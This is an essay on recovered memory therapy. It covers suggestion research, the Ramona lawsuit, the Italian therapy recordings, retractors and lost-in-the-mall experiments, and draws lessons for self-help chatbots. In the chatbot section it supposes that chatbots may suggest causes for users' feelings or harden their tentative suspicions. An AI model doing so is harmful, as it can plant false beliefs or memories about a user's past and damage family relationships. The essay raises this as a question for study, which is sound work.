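# Recovered memory therapy and its lessons for chatbots that help people interpret themselves

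## Memory, suggestion and the dispute over recovered memories

Recovered memory therapy is critics' name for a loose set of practices by which therapists tried to bring back memories of childhood abuse that their patients did not know they had. These practices were most prominent in the United States in the 1980s and 1990s. A recovered memory is a memory of an event that the person reports having been unable to recall for a long time. It may be true, false or a mixture. Some patients came to remember, in detail and with conviction, abuse that had not happened, and broke with the parents they now held responsible. The long dispute that followed, known as the memory wars, led to research and professional rules on how to ask people about their past without suggesting the answers.

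Those rules may now have a second use. People talk to chatbots about their moods, families and childhoods, and the chatbots reply with questions, labels and explanations. Therapy and chatbot conversations both involve self-interpretation, which means forming an account of one's own feelings, motives or past. In both, the therapist or chatbot helps form that account, and how much they can change it depends on how memory works.

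### Remembering as reconstruction

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued in 1932 that remembering is closer to construction than to reproduction. He held that people piece together fragments of past experience, guided by what they have learned since and by how they now see themselves and the world. The review *Why do prospective and retrospective measures of maltreatment differ?* connects this with a later theory that a memory becomes unstable whenever someone recalls it, and that new information can enter it before it settles again.

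Memories can change without anyone else interfering. Pope (1996), in *Memory, Abuse, and Science*, quotes William James, who wrote in 1890 that the most frequent source of false memory is the accounts we give to other people. We make the story simpler and more interesting than the truth, at first knowingly, and before long we remember the story. Psychologists use the term "suggestion" for information or an expectation from someone else that changes what a person believes or remembers, whether or not anyone intended the change.

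In a famous experiment, Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and gave them a questionnaire after each. One question asked about how fast the cars were going when they hit each other. The verb varied between five groups of nine students. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour with "smashed", 39.3 with "collided", 38.1 with "bumped", 34.0 with "hit" and 31.8 with "contacted". The real speed of the cars made much less difference. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the average estimate was 37.7 miles per hour for a crash at 20 miles per hour, and 39.7 and 36.1 for the two crashes at 40.

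The verb may have changed the students' speed estimates without changing their memories of the crash. A student wavering between 30 and 40, for example, could have chosen the higher number because of the wording. So Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment. They showed 150 students a film containing a four-second accident, then asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked another 50 the same question with "hit", and asked the remaining 50 nothing about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, the students answered ten questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass. The film contained none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of those who had not been asked about speed. Higher speed estimates explain part of the difference, since fast crashes break glass. But among students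 who had given similar estimates, those who had read "smashed" were still more likely to report glass, by about 12 percentage points on average.

Loftus and Palmer proposed that what a person perceives at the time and what they pick up afterwards merge in memory until the person cannot tell which detail came from where. Their data fit this explanation but do not quite prove it. The students ticked a box, and a tick could mean that a student remembered seeing glass on the road or guessed that so bad a crash must have broken something. Two thirds of the "smashed" group also answered correctly. But the suggestion was only one verb, read once in a questionnaire from an experimenter with no stake in the reply. Later studies replicated the effect of the verb, according to *Prototype Effect and the Persuasiveness of Generalizations*, a paper on how the category someone puts a case into affects their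 view of it.

### Belief, recollection and meaning

It is unclear from the ticked box what had changed in the students' minds. A therapist, a friend or a chatbot can change a person's belief that something happened, their experience of remembering it, or what a real event means to them.

People usually remember the events they believe happened to them, but they can also believe in an event without remembering it. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* (Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a first birthday, which most people are sure they had but do not remember. If the event never happened, the belief is a false belief about the past. A false memory also involves the experience of remembering an event that did not happen or that happened very differently. The psychologist Jean Piaget had a false memory that persisted after he stopped believing it. *Unringing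 the bell*, a study of how to undo false memories after an experiment, recounts that he remembered his nanny fighting off a man who tried to kidnap him. He learned as an adult that she had made the story up, but he could still picture the attack.

*Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* summarises work by Scoboria, Mazzoni, Kirsch and Relyea, who proposed that plausibility, belief and memory are nested. People who remember an event normally believe it happened, and people who believe it happened find it plausible, but they can find an event plausible without believing in it, or believe in it without remembering it. Participants' ratings of ten possible childhood events supported the model, though cases like Piaget's are exceptions. Zhang and colleagues add that false beliefs are easier to create than false recollections, and that the credibility of whoever supplies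 the information affects belief but not how vivid the recollection is. Once someone believes in the event, they may fill it in from their general idea of how such events go, or with details from other episodes in their life. That would help explain why a false memory can convince the person who has it, since the helper may have supplied only the claim, while the images come from the person's own knowledge and experience.

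Studies do not always distinguish false memories from false beliefs. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2017) describes an experiment by Smeets and colleagues on nonexistent film footage of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. Two thirds of the participants seemed to say that they remembered the footage, but closer questioning showed that in 80% of these cases they only believed they had seen it. Any reported rate of false memories therefore depends on whether the researchers counted such beliefs. False beliefs can still do plenty of harm, since a daughter who is certain that her father abused her may break with him completely even if she has no memory of abuse.

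The meaning of a remembered event can also change, even when the memory is accurate. A child may not understand an act of abuse as abuse and may feel no great distress at the time. *Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form* describes how an adult who recalls the event with a better understanding of abuse can recognize it as abuse for the first time and become distressed decades later. People sometimes experience this as the return of a lost memory. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2025), in *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse*, cite a survey of 3,346 French people in which about a third of those who reported a recovered memory said they had always had the memory and later came to see the event as abusive.

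Such a reinterpretation may be right, or it may be wrong, as when someone relabels a strict but ordinary upbringing as abuse. It is also harder to check than a memory. Corroboration, meaning evidence from a source other than the person's own memory, can establish that a father shouted at the dinner table in 1985, but not that the shouting explains his daughter's unhappiness at forty.

### Repression and the search for hidden abuse

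The therapists at the centre of the controversy based their explanation of adult unhappiness on repression, the idea that the mind automatically blocks traumatic memories, which can later return intact. The idea comes from Sigmund Freud. Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2019), who reject it in *The Return of the Repressed*, divide it into three claims: that people repress traumatic experiences, that the repressed material makes them ill, and that they must recover it to get better. Critics object that people generally remember traumatic events well, and that nobody can test for a memory that is by definition inaccessible, an argument Otgaar and colleagues repeated in 2025. Brewin (2020), in *Tilting at Windmills*, replies that people do sometimes forget traumatic events and recall them later, often with corroboration, and that only the mechanism is in dispute.

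These three claims shaped how therapists who accepted them worked. Otgaar and colleagues write in the 2019 paper that many clinicians seem to have taken patients' anxiety, depression or eating disorders as signs of long-repressed abuse, and that some told patients who remembered no abuse that their unconscious might be hiding it. A patient's denial therefore could not count against the theory. To get past such denials, practitioners used hypnosis, guided imagery, dream interpretation, diaries and repeated prompting.

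It is hard to say how many therapists thought this way. In Michael Yapko's 1994 survey, 59% of 869 clinicians agreed that events "we know occurred but can't remember are repressed memories". Brewin points out that people who agree with a single statement like this may mean only that people forget painful things, sometimes on purpose. Yapko also asked a less ambiguous question, and 34% of the therapists with a master's degree and 23% of those with a doctorate agreed that traumatic memories uncovered through hypnosis are authentic.

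The case of Lynn Price Gondolf illustrates this reasoning. Gondolf went to a therapist about an eating disorder and, when he asked about sexual experiences in childhood, told him that an uncle had repeatedly raped her. Although this was enough to explain her symptoms, the therapist thought they were too severe to have no other cause and began to suggest that her parents had abused her as well. After enough repetition, she believed it. Years later, with a different therapist and in a drug rehabilitation programme that dealt with the present, she concluded that her parents had not abused her, and they eventually reconciled. Otgaar and colleagues, in their 2025 review, describe her as perhaps one of the first public retractors, people who recovered memories of abuse and later decided that they were false.

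Books spread the same idea to people who had no therapist. The best known was *The Courage to Heal* (1988), a self-help guide for women who had survived sexual abuse as children. Its readers included many real victims, and it offered them supportive advice. But a sentence in its introduction suggested that a woman who thought she had been abused but didn't remember it probably had been, according to The Stacks Reader's *war of remembrance*. That magazine article, from the early years of the dispute, is mainly about a family whose members read the book from opposite sides of the dispute.

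### The False Memory Syndrome Foundation

Jennifer Freyd was a psychology professor at the University of Oregon who studied memory. In December 1990, shortly before her parents were due to visit, she started seeing a therapist, who asked in the second session whether she had any history of sexual abuse. She answered "No, but …" and talked about things in her family that had always disturbed her. By her account, images of rape came to her a few hours later. Within days her husband told her parents that she was beginning to remember abuse by her father. Peter Freyd, a mathematician, denied it and passed a lie detector test, but the result convinced only people who already believed him. His daughter later told The Stacks Reader that she believed the memories were true but had no way to corroborate them.

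The therapist's question may have planted an idea in someone already in distress, or it may have been a routine enquiry that first allowed a real memory to emerge. The family's account of the therapy is consistent with both.

Peter and Pamela Freyd settled on the first reading. In October 1991 Pamela Freyd published an account of the affair under the name Jane Doe. A *Philadelphia Inquirer* columnist wrote about it, the couple advertised for parents in the same position, and by February 1992 they had heard from 180 families. In March they founded the False Memory Syndrome Foundation, which had more than 7,500 member families in under two years. Its scientific board included Aaron Beck, widely regarded as the founder of cognitive therapy, and Elizabeth Loftus of the car-crash study, who also co-wrote the 2019 attack on repression.

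The syndrome in the foundation's name was a proposed disorder in which a person's identity and relationships centre on an objectively false memory of trauma. Pope asked how anyone had established in each case that the memories were false, and found no adequate account of the method in the scientific literature. He also noticed that the foundation doubted reports of abuse that lacked outside proof but accepted retractions that lacked it too. Seventeen researchers signed a statement calling the syndrome "a non-psychological term originated by a private foundation" for accused parents, and asking colleagues to leave the term to the popular press.

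A harsher objection was that the foundation served the accused, including the guilty. Many early members faced lawsuits from their adult children, Mad in America reports, and board members often testified as experts when accusations went to court. *The Memory War* (Heaney, 2021), in *New York* magazine, credits the Freyds with a school of psychology that has helped defend countless sex offenders. *The Rise and Fall of the False Memory Syndrome Foundation*, in ISSTD News, makes a similar case more heatedly. The society that publishes ISSTD News is made up of trauma therapists, whose profession the foundation attacked, and it gave Jennifer Freyd an award in 2016. But several of the foundation's own board members privately told the reporter for The Stacks Reader that they assumed some of the parents were guilty.

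This matters for figures that rely on accounts from accused families, though not for whether suggestion can create a memory. One survey of 1,847 such families, which Otgaar and colleagues cite in the 2025 review, found that 86% of the accusers were in therapy when they made the accusation and that 92% of the accusations involved repressed memories. Those answers came from the parents, and in many cases the sons and daughters they were describing no longer spoke to them.

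The foundation dissolved on 31 December 2019. Its closing notice, reproduced by Bartholomew's Notes (2020) in *Trauma Therapists Renew Attacks on “False Memory”*, explained that the need for it had "diminished dramatically over the years". ISSTD News suggested instead that the exposure of abuse in churches, schools and families had overtaken the foundation. By then, there was less disagreement about practice than about theory. Brewin, who is unsympathetic to the foundation's cause, holds that since the 1990s the field has generally accepted that suggestive techniques are hazardous for patients who remember no abuse.

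### Chatbots as helpers

Three kinds of chatbot now help people interpret themselves. AI companions are meant to provide company. Users talk to them as they would to a friend, partner or confidant, often for months, and the companions may store what they are told. Coaching bots are meant to help users reach a goal, such as forming a better habit, making a decision about a job or arguing more calmly with a spouse, and they typically ask users to reflect on what is holding them back. Therapy bots are meant to relieve distress such as anxiety or low mood, often through exercises that psychologists developed for treatment by human therapists. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind current chatbots, have blurred these lines because a general-purpose chatbot can do all three jobs in one evening, even if no one decided that it should.

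The therapists' error was to begin with an explanation, convey it through questions and expectations, and treat what the patient then produced as confirmation. Even a chatbot that favours no theory about hidden abuse may suggest a cause for a feeling the user has only described, or restate the user's tentative suspicion more firmly. Do chatbots that help people interpret themselves repeat the therapists' error? If so, does this change what users believe happened, what they seem to remember, or what they think their lives mean?

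## How therapy produced memories of abuse: two court cases

Therapists rarely taped their sessions with patients who recovered memories, so evidence of what they said usually comes from people with a stake in the answer. Two court cases left better evidence than most. In California, the participants in a few months of treatment testified about it under oath in a series of lawsuits. In Italy, a camera recorded a girl's first fourteen therapy sessions. Both cases show how a patient who at first reported no memory of abuse came to report one, though neither proves that the abuse did not happen.

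### Ramona v. Isabella

In the summer of 1989 Stephanie Ramona found her daughter Holly, home from her first year at university, vomiting in the bathroom. Holly admitted she thought she had an eating disorder, and her mother arranged for her to see Marche Isabella, a family counsellor in Irvine, where Holly was studying. The fullest account of what followed is *Ramona v. Superior Court* (1997), a California Court of Appeal ruling in one of the later lawsuits. Apart from Holly's testimony, the two sides agreed on most of the facts.

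Before the first appointment, Isabella told Stephanie that up to 80% of people with eating disorders had suffered sexual abuse. Stephanie then asked Holly whether her father, Gary, had abused her, and Holly did not say that he had. Stephanie and Isabella later disagreed about who had raised the subject. *Spectral Evidence The Ramona Case* (Frederick, 1998), a short review of a journalist's book about the case, reports that Stephanie said Isabella had raised it, while Isabella recalled Stephanie asking whether Holly might be a victim. On either account, the idea came to Holly from other people before her treatment began.

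At the first session, in September, Isabella asked Holly whether she had been sexually abused, and said that 60 to 80% of her patients with eating disorders had experienced abuse of some kind. Holly again reported none. The question alone would be easy to defend, since many patients don't bring up abuse unless someone asks, but by adding the statistic Isabella let Holly know that a yes would not surprise her. Several weeks later Holly joined Isabella's therapy group for women with eating disorders, some of whom were survivors of sexual abuse.

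In January 1990, on the drive back to university with her mother, Holly began to see images of her father. In one he was sitting next to her on a bed, rubbing her thigh. The images seemed to come from when she was between five and eight. She later told a psychiatric examiner that they were like a "freeze frame", with less movement than an ordinary memory and nothing before or after. At first she did not know whether they were memories.

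Then a woman from the group told Holly that an interview under sodium amytal, a barbiturate sedative popularly thought of as a truth serum, had confirmed her own abuse. Isabella assured Holly that only people with special training could lie under the drug. Holly asked for an interview to find out whether her images were true, and on 14 March Isabella and a psychiatrist, Richard Rose, questioned her under sodium amytal in a hospital. Nobody recorded the interview. According to Isabella's notes, Holly described her father raping her. Holly later testified that only one incident was new to her, the rape of her grandmother by the grandmother's brothers, and neither she nor her mother knew whether that had happened.

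Holly still had doubts when she heard afterwards what she had said. Isabella, Rose, a nurse and Holly's mother all assured her that she had not lied, and she became convinced that her father had molested her. If her testimony is right, the interview added little to the images she already had, but it made her believe them. Everyone involved treated the interview as a test of whether the images were true, although it could hardly have shown them to be false. They accepted whatever she said under the drug, including a claim about her grandmother that nobody in the room could check, and gave less weight to the doubts she expressed when sober.

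Holly confronted her father, who denied the abuse. Stephanie divorced him, and he lost his job as an executive at the Robert Mondavi Winery. In 1992 Holly had more flashbacks, this time of being abused between the ages of 12 and 16. By then she had sued her father, and he had sued Isabella, Rose and the hospital, although he had never been their patient.

When the trial opened in March 1994, Rose denied implanting any memories and told reporters that Holly "came to us with all the memories she reported" (Los Angeles Times, *Father Says Doctors Implanted Abuse Memory*, 1994). Holly may have had the memories by the time she saw Rose, but she had seen Isabella first and had mentioned no abuse during her first months with her. In May the jury awarded Gary Ramona $500,000 of the $8 million he had asked for. The foreman said that the therapists had not acted maliciously, "but clearly there was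 some negligence" (Roanoke Times, 1994).

The jury found that the therapists had "negligently reinforced" false memories. But the foreman stressed that the jurors were still uncertain whether anyone had molested Holly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verdict Heats Up Memory Debate* (1994). These statements are hard to reconcile unless the jurors thought some memories were false and could not decide about the rest. In any case, they were judging the treatment, and "reinforced" is weaker than the father's accusation that the therapists had "implanted" the memories.

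Holly did not change her mind. She told the Los Angeles Times that she resented the suggestion that someone could make her believe in a rape that never happened, and that she, not her therapists, was responsible for her memories, if anyone was. She was grateful for the memories, which had explained her strange relationship with her father and helped her control her bingeing and depression. An explanation can bring this kind of relief whether or not it is true, so her improvement does not show whether the memories were accurate.

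The verdict alarmed therapists. The head of a Californian association of family therapists told the Roanoke Times that a therapist whose patient has incorrect memories "still has a duty to start from that point", and that the threat of lawsuits from third parties would make this harder. That is a reasonable description of a therapist's job, but Holly had started with doubts, and her therapists had argued her out of them.

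Holly's own suit against her father ended in 1997, when the California Court of Appeal ruled that she could not testify about the abuse. The judges relied on Martin Orne, a psychiatrist who gave evidence for her father. Orne stated that people under sodium amytal are more open to suggestion, and that what they say is no more reliable than what they say when drunk. Even Holly's expert accepted that the drug increased the risk of contaminating a memory. The ruling also covered the flashbacks of 1992, because Holly had produced no evidence that her memory was reliable two years after the interview. The judges declined to decide whether people can repress memories of abuse and later recall them accurately.

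### From a symptom to a hidden cause

Isabella's remark about eating disorders invited listeners to infer, as was common at the time, that a patient with a symptom that often goes with abuse had probably been abused. How good this inference is depends on figures that the remark did not include.

Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that 15% of people suffered abuse as children, and that a certain symptom occurs in 40% of them and in 25% of everyone else. Among 2,000 people the numbers would look like this:

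| | With the symptom | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abused | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Not abused | 425 | 1,275 | 1,700 |
| Total | 545 | 1,455 | 2,000 |

Of the 545 people with the symptom, 120 suffered abuse, which is 22%. Written as a formula, this is

$$P(\text{abuse} \mid \text{symptom}) = \frac{0.15 \times 0.40}{0.15 \times 0.40 + 0.85 \times 0.25} \approx 0.22$$

The symptom is evidence of abuse, because it raises the probability from 15% to 22%. But a therapist who inferred abuse from it every time would be wrong in almost four cases out of five. Experience with abused patients will not correct the mistake, because she learns from it only how often they have the symptom. She also needs to know how often people who were not abused have it. The probability would reach 80%, the highest figure Isabella gave, only if no more than 30 of the 1,700 people without a history of abuse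 (fewer than 2%) had the symptom.

A therapist can instead count how many of her own patients with the symptom report abuse, without doing this arithmetic. Isabella's second figure, 60 to 80%, was of this kind. Such a count can mislead even if it is accurate for one practice, for instance because a counsellor known for treating abuse attracts patients who have suffered it. "Abuse of some kind" is also a broad category. If the count includes memories that first appeared in treatment, every recovered memory strengthens the case for looking for the next one.

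The patient's own answer is also evidence. Suppose that half of the abused people with the symptom would deny the abuse when asked, out of shame or because they had forgotten it, and that everyone with the symptom who had not been abused would truthfully say no. Then 60 abused people and 425 others would say no, so a denial would lower the probability of abuse from 22% to about 12%. A therapist who believes in repression would not lower her estimate this way, because she expects both groups to say no.

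Even a correct guess that someone was abused may be wrong about what caused the symptom. In the invented population, a quarter of people develop the symptom without any abuse. At that rate, 75 of the 300 abused people would have had it anyway, which leaves 45 whose symptom the abuse could explain, or 8% of everyone who has it. Such a percentage also can't identify an abuser, yet Stephanie Ramona heard a statistic about eating disorders and asked her daughter about one particular man.

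### The Italian therapy sessions

In the Italian case, social workers had known the family for years. *A court ruled case on therapy‐induced false memories* (Otgaar, Curci and colleagues, 2022), which analyses the case, calls the girl Sara and the therapist Dr X. In 2015, when Sara was 15, her mother told social workers that a teenage boyfriend had sexually abused Sara. Sara was angry that her mother had broken her confidence, and the social workers questioned her at length. They later told her that a friend of her father's had also abused her when she was a small child, but she had no memory of this.

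Social services then placed Sara in therapy with Dr X from February to October 2016. Social workers watched the sessions through a mirror.

At first Sara said that she did not remember any abuse by her father's friend and had learned of it from social services. She had only a blurred image of herself in a pink dress, sitting on a sofa next to the man. She could not place the image in time and did not know what had happened on that occasion.

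Dr X asked her what she remembered "of this abuse you suffered". The question was open-ended, but it took the abuse for granted. Otgaar and colleagues found many such suggestive questions, which contain details the person has not mentioned or imply the wanted answer. In others, Dr X supplied the content himself and Sara only had to agree. At one point he said that he might be "dreaming up" the idea, but that older men had possibly hurt her in the past, and she nodded. He asked whether it was her father's friend who had put his hands on her in a disturbing way, and she said yes. When he added "on your body, eh?", she murmured in agreement.

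As the sessions went on, the image on the sofa developed. Sara said it was "not a picture anymore but like a short movie". She added the man's face and his hand, and eventually described him touching her sexually. She now had a recollection to go with the belief she had received from social workers.

Her father entered the story more gradually. Dr X asked whether he too was connected with "bad experiences of maltreatment and abuse". Sara began to say that she often confused her father with his friend and could not understand why the two men were "always so similar". In the fourteenth session Dr X used techniques from EMDR (eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing), a trauma treatment in which patients recall a distressing memory while following the therapist's moving finger with their eyes. During that session her father replaced the friend in the scene, and Sara identified him as her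 abuser.

After the therapy she was no longer certain. She said that she saw too much similarity between the two men and did not know what had happened with which of them. Otgaar and colleagues call the result a false memory of abuse by her father. Their excerpts could equally describe a girl who had lost track of where her images came from, now felt that she remembered the scene, and kept changing her mind about who the culprit was.

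Dr X spoke 3,291 words on average and Sara spoke 1,219. His sentences averaged 21 words and hers 12, and she often answered with just "yes". When the therapist does nearly three quarters of the talking, most of the material in the conversation comes from him, although talking a lot is not suggestive in itself.

Some of the analysis is less convincing. Otgaar and colleagues chose the excerpts to support their claims. As evidence that Dr X encouraged Sara to imagine events, they quote him telling her that she had "imagined taking the distance from everybody" to avoid unpleasant risks, but there he is interpreting her behaviour, not asking her to picture anything. The role of EMDR is also in dispute. The case report itself cites conflicting studies on whether eye movements make false memories more likely, and Callus, Gallina and Fernandez (2024), in their published reply *EMDR*, object to the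 claim that the treatment can induce false memories of trauma. Sara's last session used EMDR after months of suggestion, so it cannot show what effect the eye movements had.

In November 2021 an Italian court sentenced Dr X to four years in prison. It found that his "highly suggestive and inducive methods" had implanted a false memory that Sara's father had abused her. Otgaar and colleagues knew of no earlier criminal case with such a finding.

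The conviction no longer stands. The case report is anonymous, but its dates, sentence and professional bans match those published by the local news site Reggionline for a psychotherapist in the Bibbiano affair, a national scandal over social workers accused of removing children from their parents on false grounds. An appeal court acquitted that therapist in June 2023, according to ANSA's *Psychiatrist cleared on appeal in fostering abuse case* (2023), and Italy's highest court made the acquittal final in April 2024. He was acquitted of injuring his patient on the ground that the alleged offence did not exist (ANSA, 2024). He has always maintained that he behaved correctly, and he said after the first verdict that the argument belonged in the academy, not in a courtroom. He has since won damages from a columnist over an article that judges considered defamatory, and an appeal court upheld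 that decision in 2026, according to Sky TG24's *Bibbiano, respinto appello di Lucarelli* (2026).

So the title of the case report is out of date, and nobody can now cite the case as one in which the courts established that a therapist implanted a memory. A separate trial of other defendants in the affair shows how hard this is to prove. The prosecution argued that therapists had used EMDR and suggestive questions to produce false memories, injuring the children. The judges found no proof of a link between the therapy and the alleged injuries, Reggionline reports. They severely criticized the prosecution's experts, who had interviewed the children only long afterwards and based their assessments on intuition, without explaining their criteria or citing research.

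Sara's account changed over eight months of sessions in which, judging by the published excerpts, the therapist repeatedly assumed that she was a victim of abuse. Despite the acquittal, this is good evidence that suggestion contributed to the change. It is weaker evidence about her childhood, because the recordings begin in 2016 and a suggestive question can be about something that really happened.

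### Retractors

Other patients besides Lynn Price Gondolf have taken back accusations that began in therapy. For their 2025 review, Otgaar and colleagues searched for all peer-reviewed journal articles about retractors published in English since 1990. They found 17, ten of which were empirical studies.

Two surveys of retractors, people who later disavowed their recovered memories of abuse, found that most had recovered the memories in therapy. In the first, 19 of 20 had, and the other had recovered them after reading *The Courage to Heal*. In the second, 37 of 40 had, and 33 said that their therapist had suggested abuse before they remembered any. Twenty-eight had also read the book.

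In a study of 56 retractors, the psychologist Joseph de Rivera compared several explanations of how this happened. Twenty-three seemed to have trusted the therapist so completely that they stopped making up their own minds. Ten seemed instead to have looked for a story that explained their troubles and constructed a false one with the therapist's help. Two had mainly taken on the role of a survivor and interpreted their symptoms to suit it, and the others showed some mixture. An overbearing therapist is therefore not always necessary, since some of these patients were already searching for an explanation and the therapist helped them develop one.

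Retractors took longer to give up the memories than to acquire them. In two of the studies, the reason they mentioned most was outside evidence, such as a media report that cast doubt on memories like theirs. Other people's disbelief also contributed. In one of these studies, retractors' average rating of their belief in the abuse fell from 6.1 before the retraction to 2.6 after it, but their ratings of how well they recollected it did not change significantly. Some, like Piaget with his kidnapper, could still picture an event they no longer believed in.

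A retraction has the same weakness as the memory it replaces, since both are a person's account of their own past. Critics point out that someone may withdraw a true accusation, perhaps under pressure from the family. Twenty retractors told researchers that they had felt more pressure while recovering the memories than while retracting them, but that is also their own recollection. Retractors speak of "brain-washing" and "mental torture", and one comparison found that their stories follow much the same pattern as those of people who still identify as victims. A retractor may therefore have exchanged one ready-made story for another, even if the second is the true one. Retractors are also unusual, since only 8% of the accusers in the survey of accused families mentioned earlier had retracted.

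Occasionally, a retraction can be checked. John Parker was ten when he testified that his father, Melvin Quinney, had sexually abused him, after relatives, family friends and psychologists had persuaded him of it. Quinney received a 20-year sentence in 1991. His son retracted the accusation in 2014 and spent years trying to clear him, succeeding in 2023.

In *A Case Study on Drug-Assisted Psychotherapy and Recovering and Retracting Beliefs*, Otgaar, Kloft-Heller and colleagues (2025) interviewed JK, a 54-year-old British man, and then compared his story with 157 pages of his medical records. JK was 12 when his father died. In his late teens he saw a psychiatrist about anxiety and blushing, and at first spoke of his father with affection. By his account, the psychiatrist told him that he had repressed memories of abuse by his father, and injected him with a barbiturate to bring them out. JK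 saw images of wolves, which the psychiatrist took as a sign that other men might have been involved.

JK never recovered a memory of abuse, but he came to believe he had been abused, and the belief strained his relations with his mother and brother. Years later his brother showed him a newspaper article about psychiatrists who implanted false memories, and he recognised his own treatment in it. Otgaar and colleagues judged 80 of the documents in his files relevant, and all 80 fitted his story. In a note from the early 1990s, the psychiatrist planned to add "drug-assisted psychotherapy" "to uncover some traumas". The psychiatrist had no reason to make his methods look worse than they were, so the note is better evidence than anything a retractor says decades later. The files also list amylobarbitone, the British name for the drug that Holly Ramona received.

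### How the treatments went wrong

These treatments follow a similar sequence, although not every case shows every step equally well. The therapist or someone close to the treatment has a theory, conveys it through leading questions, and rewards the patient for agreeing. With repetition, the patient becomes convinced of the theory and loses touch with people who doubt it.

Each time, the theory came before the memories. Isabella had her percentages, JK's psychiatrist believed in repressed memories, and Sara's social workers had told her about the abuse before she met Dr X. The Italian article *A proposito di Bibbiano e casi simili* warns of a "pan-traumatic" approach, in which practitioners trace every kind of disorder to trauma. A practitioner who starts from that assumption can ask a patient what she remembers of her abuse without first asking whether it happened.

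An American patient named Carl, who sued her psychiatrist, alleged that her therapists had told her she would not get well or leave the hospital unless she kept recovering memories of abuse, according to Psychiatric News. More often the reward is less crude, such as attention or comfort. Harrison Pope, a Harvard psychiatrist who helped Gary Ramona with his case, told the Los Angeles Times that therapists can lead patients "by reinforcing what they do and don't listen to". Dr X told Sara that her life was not bad, only the men she had met. This was a kind thing for an unhappy teenager to hear, but she could accept it only by also accepting that those men had harmed her.

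Each session built on the results of the last. Sara's blurred picture became a film because she and Dr X kept returning to it. But JK's treatment shows that repetition does not always produce a memory, and its effect is hard to separate from that of everything else in these cases. The cases also attracted attention because they ended badly. Patients who kept answering no to the same questions did not end up in court, so we cannot tell from these cases how often the sequence produces memories or which steps are necessary. Experiments can do more to answer those questions.

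Isolation mostly came after the belief and helped preserve it. Holly Ramona's accusation estranged her from the parent who disputed it. A juvenile court removed Sara's father's parental authority in 2017, and she did not see him again until 2019. Retractors often recalled that their therapists had come to seem like a new family. One woman de Rivera interviewed read about a lawsuit over a treatment much like hers and took it to her therapist, who told her that the two treatments were very different. She went on believing that her uncle had abused her. The belief faded only after she consulted another therapist about her marriage and stopped seeing the first one.

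## Experiments that gave people false childhood memories

Implantation studies try to make people remember a childhood event that almost certainly never happened. The experimenter chooses the event, suggests it to many people in the same way, and counts how many accept it. No court could do this for Holly Ramona or Sara. In the best-known design, the false claim seems to come from a relative. Two other designs are closer to therapy, or to a conversation with a chatbot, because the claim comes from a source that interprets the person without first-hand knowledge of their childhood. In one, a clinician explains a dream, and in the other a computer appears to have analysed a questionnaire.

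### Lost in the mall

In *Creating False Memories*, Elizabeth Loftus (1997) explained that she wanted to plant a memory that would have been at least mildly traumatic if real, but without distressing anyone. She settled on being lost in a shopping mall at about age five. One of the first people to receive the suggestion was a 14-year-old called Chris, whose older brother helped make up the story. Chris wrote about it every day for five days, along with three real events from his childhood. A few weeks later, he described the man he remembered rescuing him as oldish and balding, with glasses and a blue flannel shirt. He rated the memory 8 out of 11 for clarity, higher than two of the real ones. When the researchers told him that one of the four events was false, he chose one of the real events as the false one.

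Loftus and Pickrell (1995), in *The Formation of False Memories*, reported a fuller experiment with 24 people aged 18 to 53, 21 of them women. A relative of each participant, usually a parent or sibling, supplied three true events from early childhood and confirmed that the participant had not been lost in a mall at around the age of five. The relative also described where the family usually shopped, who came along and which shops would have attracted the child. The researchers used these details to write a false story about the participant getting lost. One woman read that she had run ahead to buy an iced drink at the K-Mart in Bremerton, lost her way, and ended up crying beside an elderly Chinese woman.

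Each participant received a booklet with the four stories, the false one always third. They wrote down what they remembered of each story, or "I do not remember this". Two interviews followed, one to two weeks apart. The interviewers were friendly but pressed for details. After the first interview, they encouraged participants to keep thinking about the events but not to discuss them with anyone.

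In the booklet, seven people reported remembering at least part of the false event. One of them later changed her mind, leaving six (25%) who still reported remembering it in both interviews. Participants remembered 68% of the true events. People who reported a false memory in the booklet described it in 50 words on average, compared with 138 for a true event. In the second interview, people with false memories rated the clarity of those memories at 3.6 out of 10 on average, and the clarity of their true ones at 6.3.

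When the researchers explained the deception, 19 of the 24 correctly picked the mall as the false story. Some of the 19 may still have believed it until then. One woman worked it out by elimination, because she was sure about a burglary and what had happened to a cat. But she then said she remembered walking around the dressing rooms and not finding her mother where her mother had said she would be.

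Everyone in the experiment received a false suggestion, so there was no control group. The experiment compared each person's false event with their true ones, and relied on the relative's word that the false one had not happened. Loftus and Pickrell called the result an "existence proof" and did not estimate what percentage of people would succumb to the suggestion. That was wise, since six out of 24 is compatible with a true rate between about 10% and 45%.

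### A larger replication

In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 pairs of participants and relatives, and published their analysis plan in advance. They excluded another 63 people because a relative thought they might really have been lost in a shopping centre. That is a third of everyone who started, so the event is common.

Coders who had not conducted the interviews read each transcript. They recorded a full memory if the participant substantially remembered the event, and a partial memory if the participant remembered even a minor part of it. Speculation alone did not count. By these criteria, 15% of participants had a false memory after the booklet, 19% in the first interview and 35% in the second. In the second interview, 10 participants had full memories and 33 had partial ones.

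In the original study the rate had not risen between interviews. Murphy and colleagues think theirs rose because they had trained their interviewers to encourage participants to imagine and speculate. When someone couldn't remember an event, the interviewer might say, "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you". The share of true events that participants remembered also rose, from 75% to 87%. So the prompting seems to have brought out more memories of both true and false events, and nothing in the interviews helped participants tell them apart.

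In her first interview, one participant remembered nothing of a childhood story that researchers had made up for her. In the second, she described running down some stairs into a clothes shop and meeting an old woman in a navy skirt. "It's weird because, last week I didn't remember any of this", she said. She had "snapshots" of it in her head. Holly Ramona had similarly described her images of her father as a freeze frame, and Sara began with a single blurred picture.

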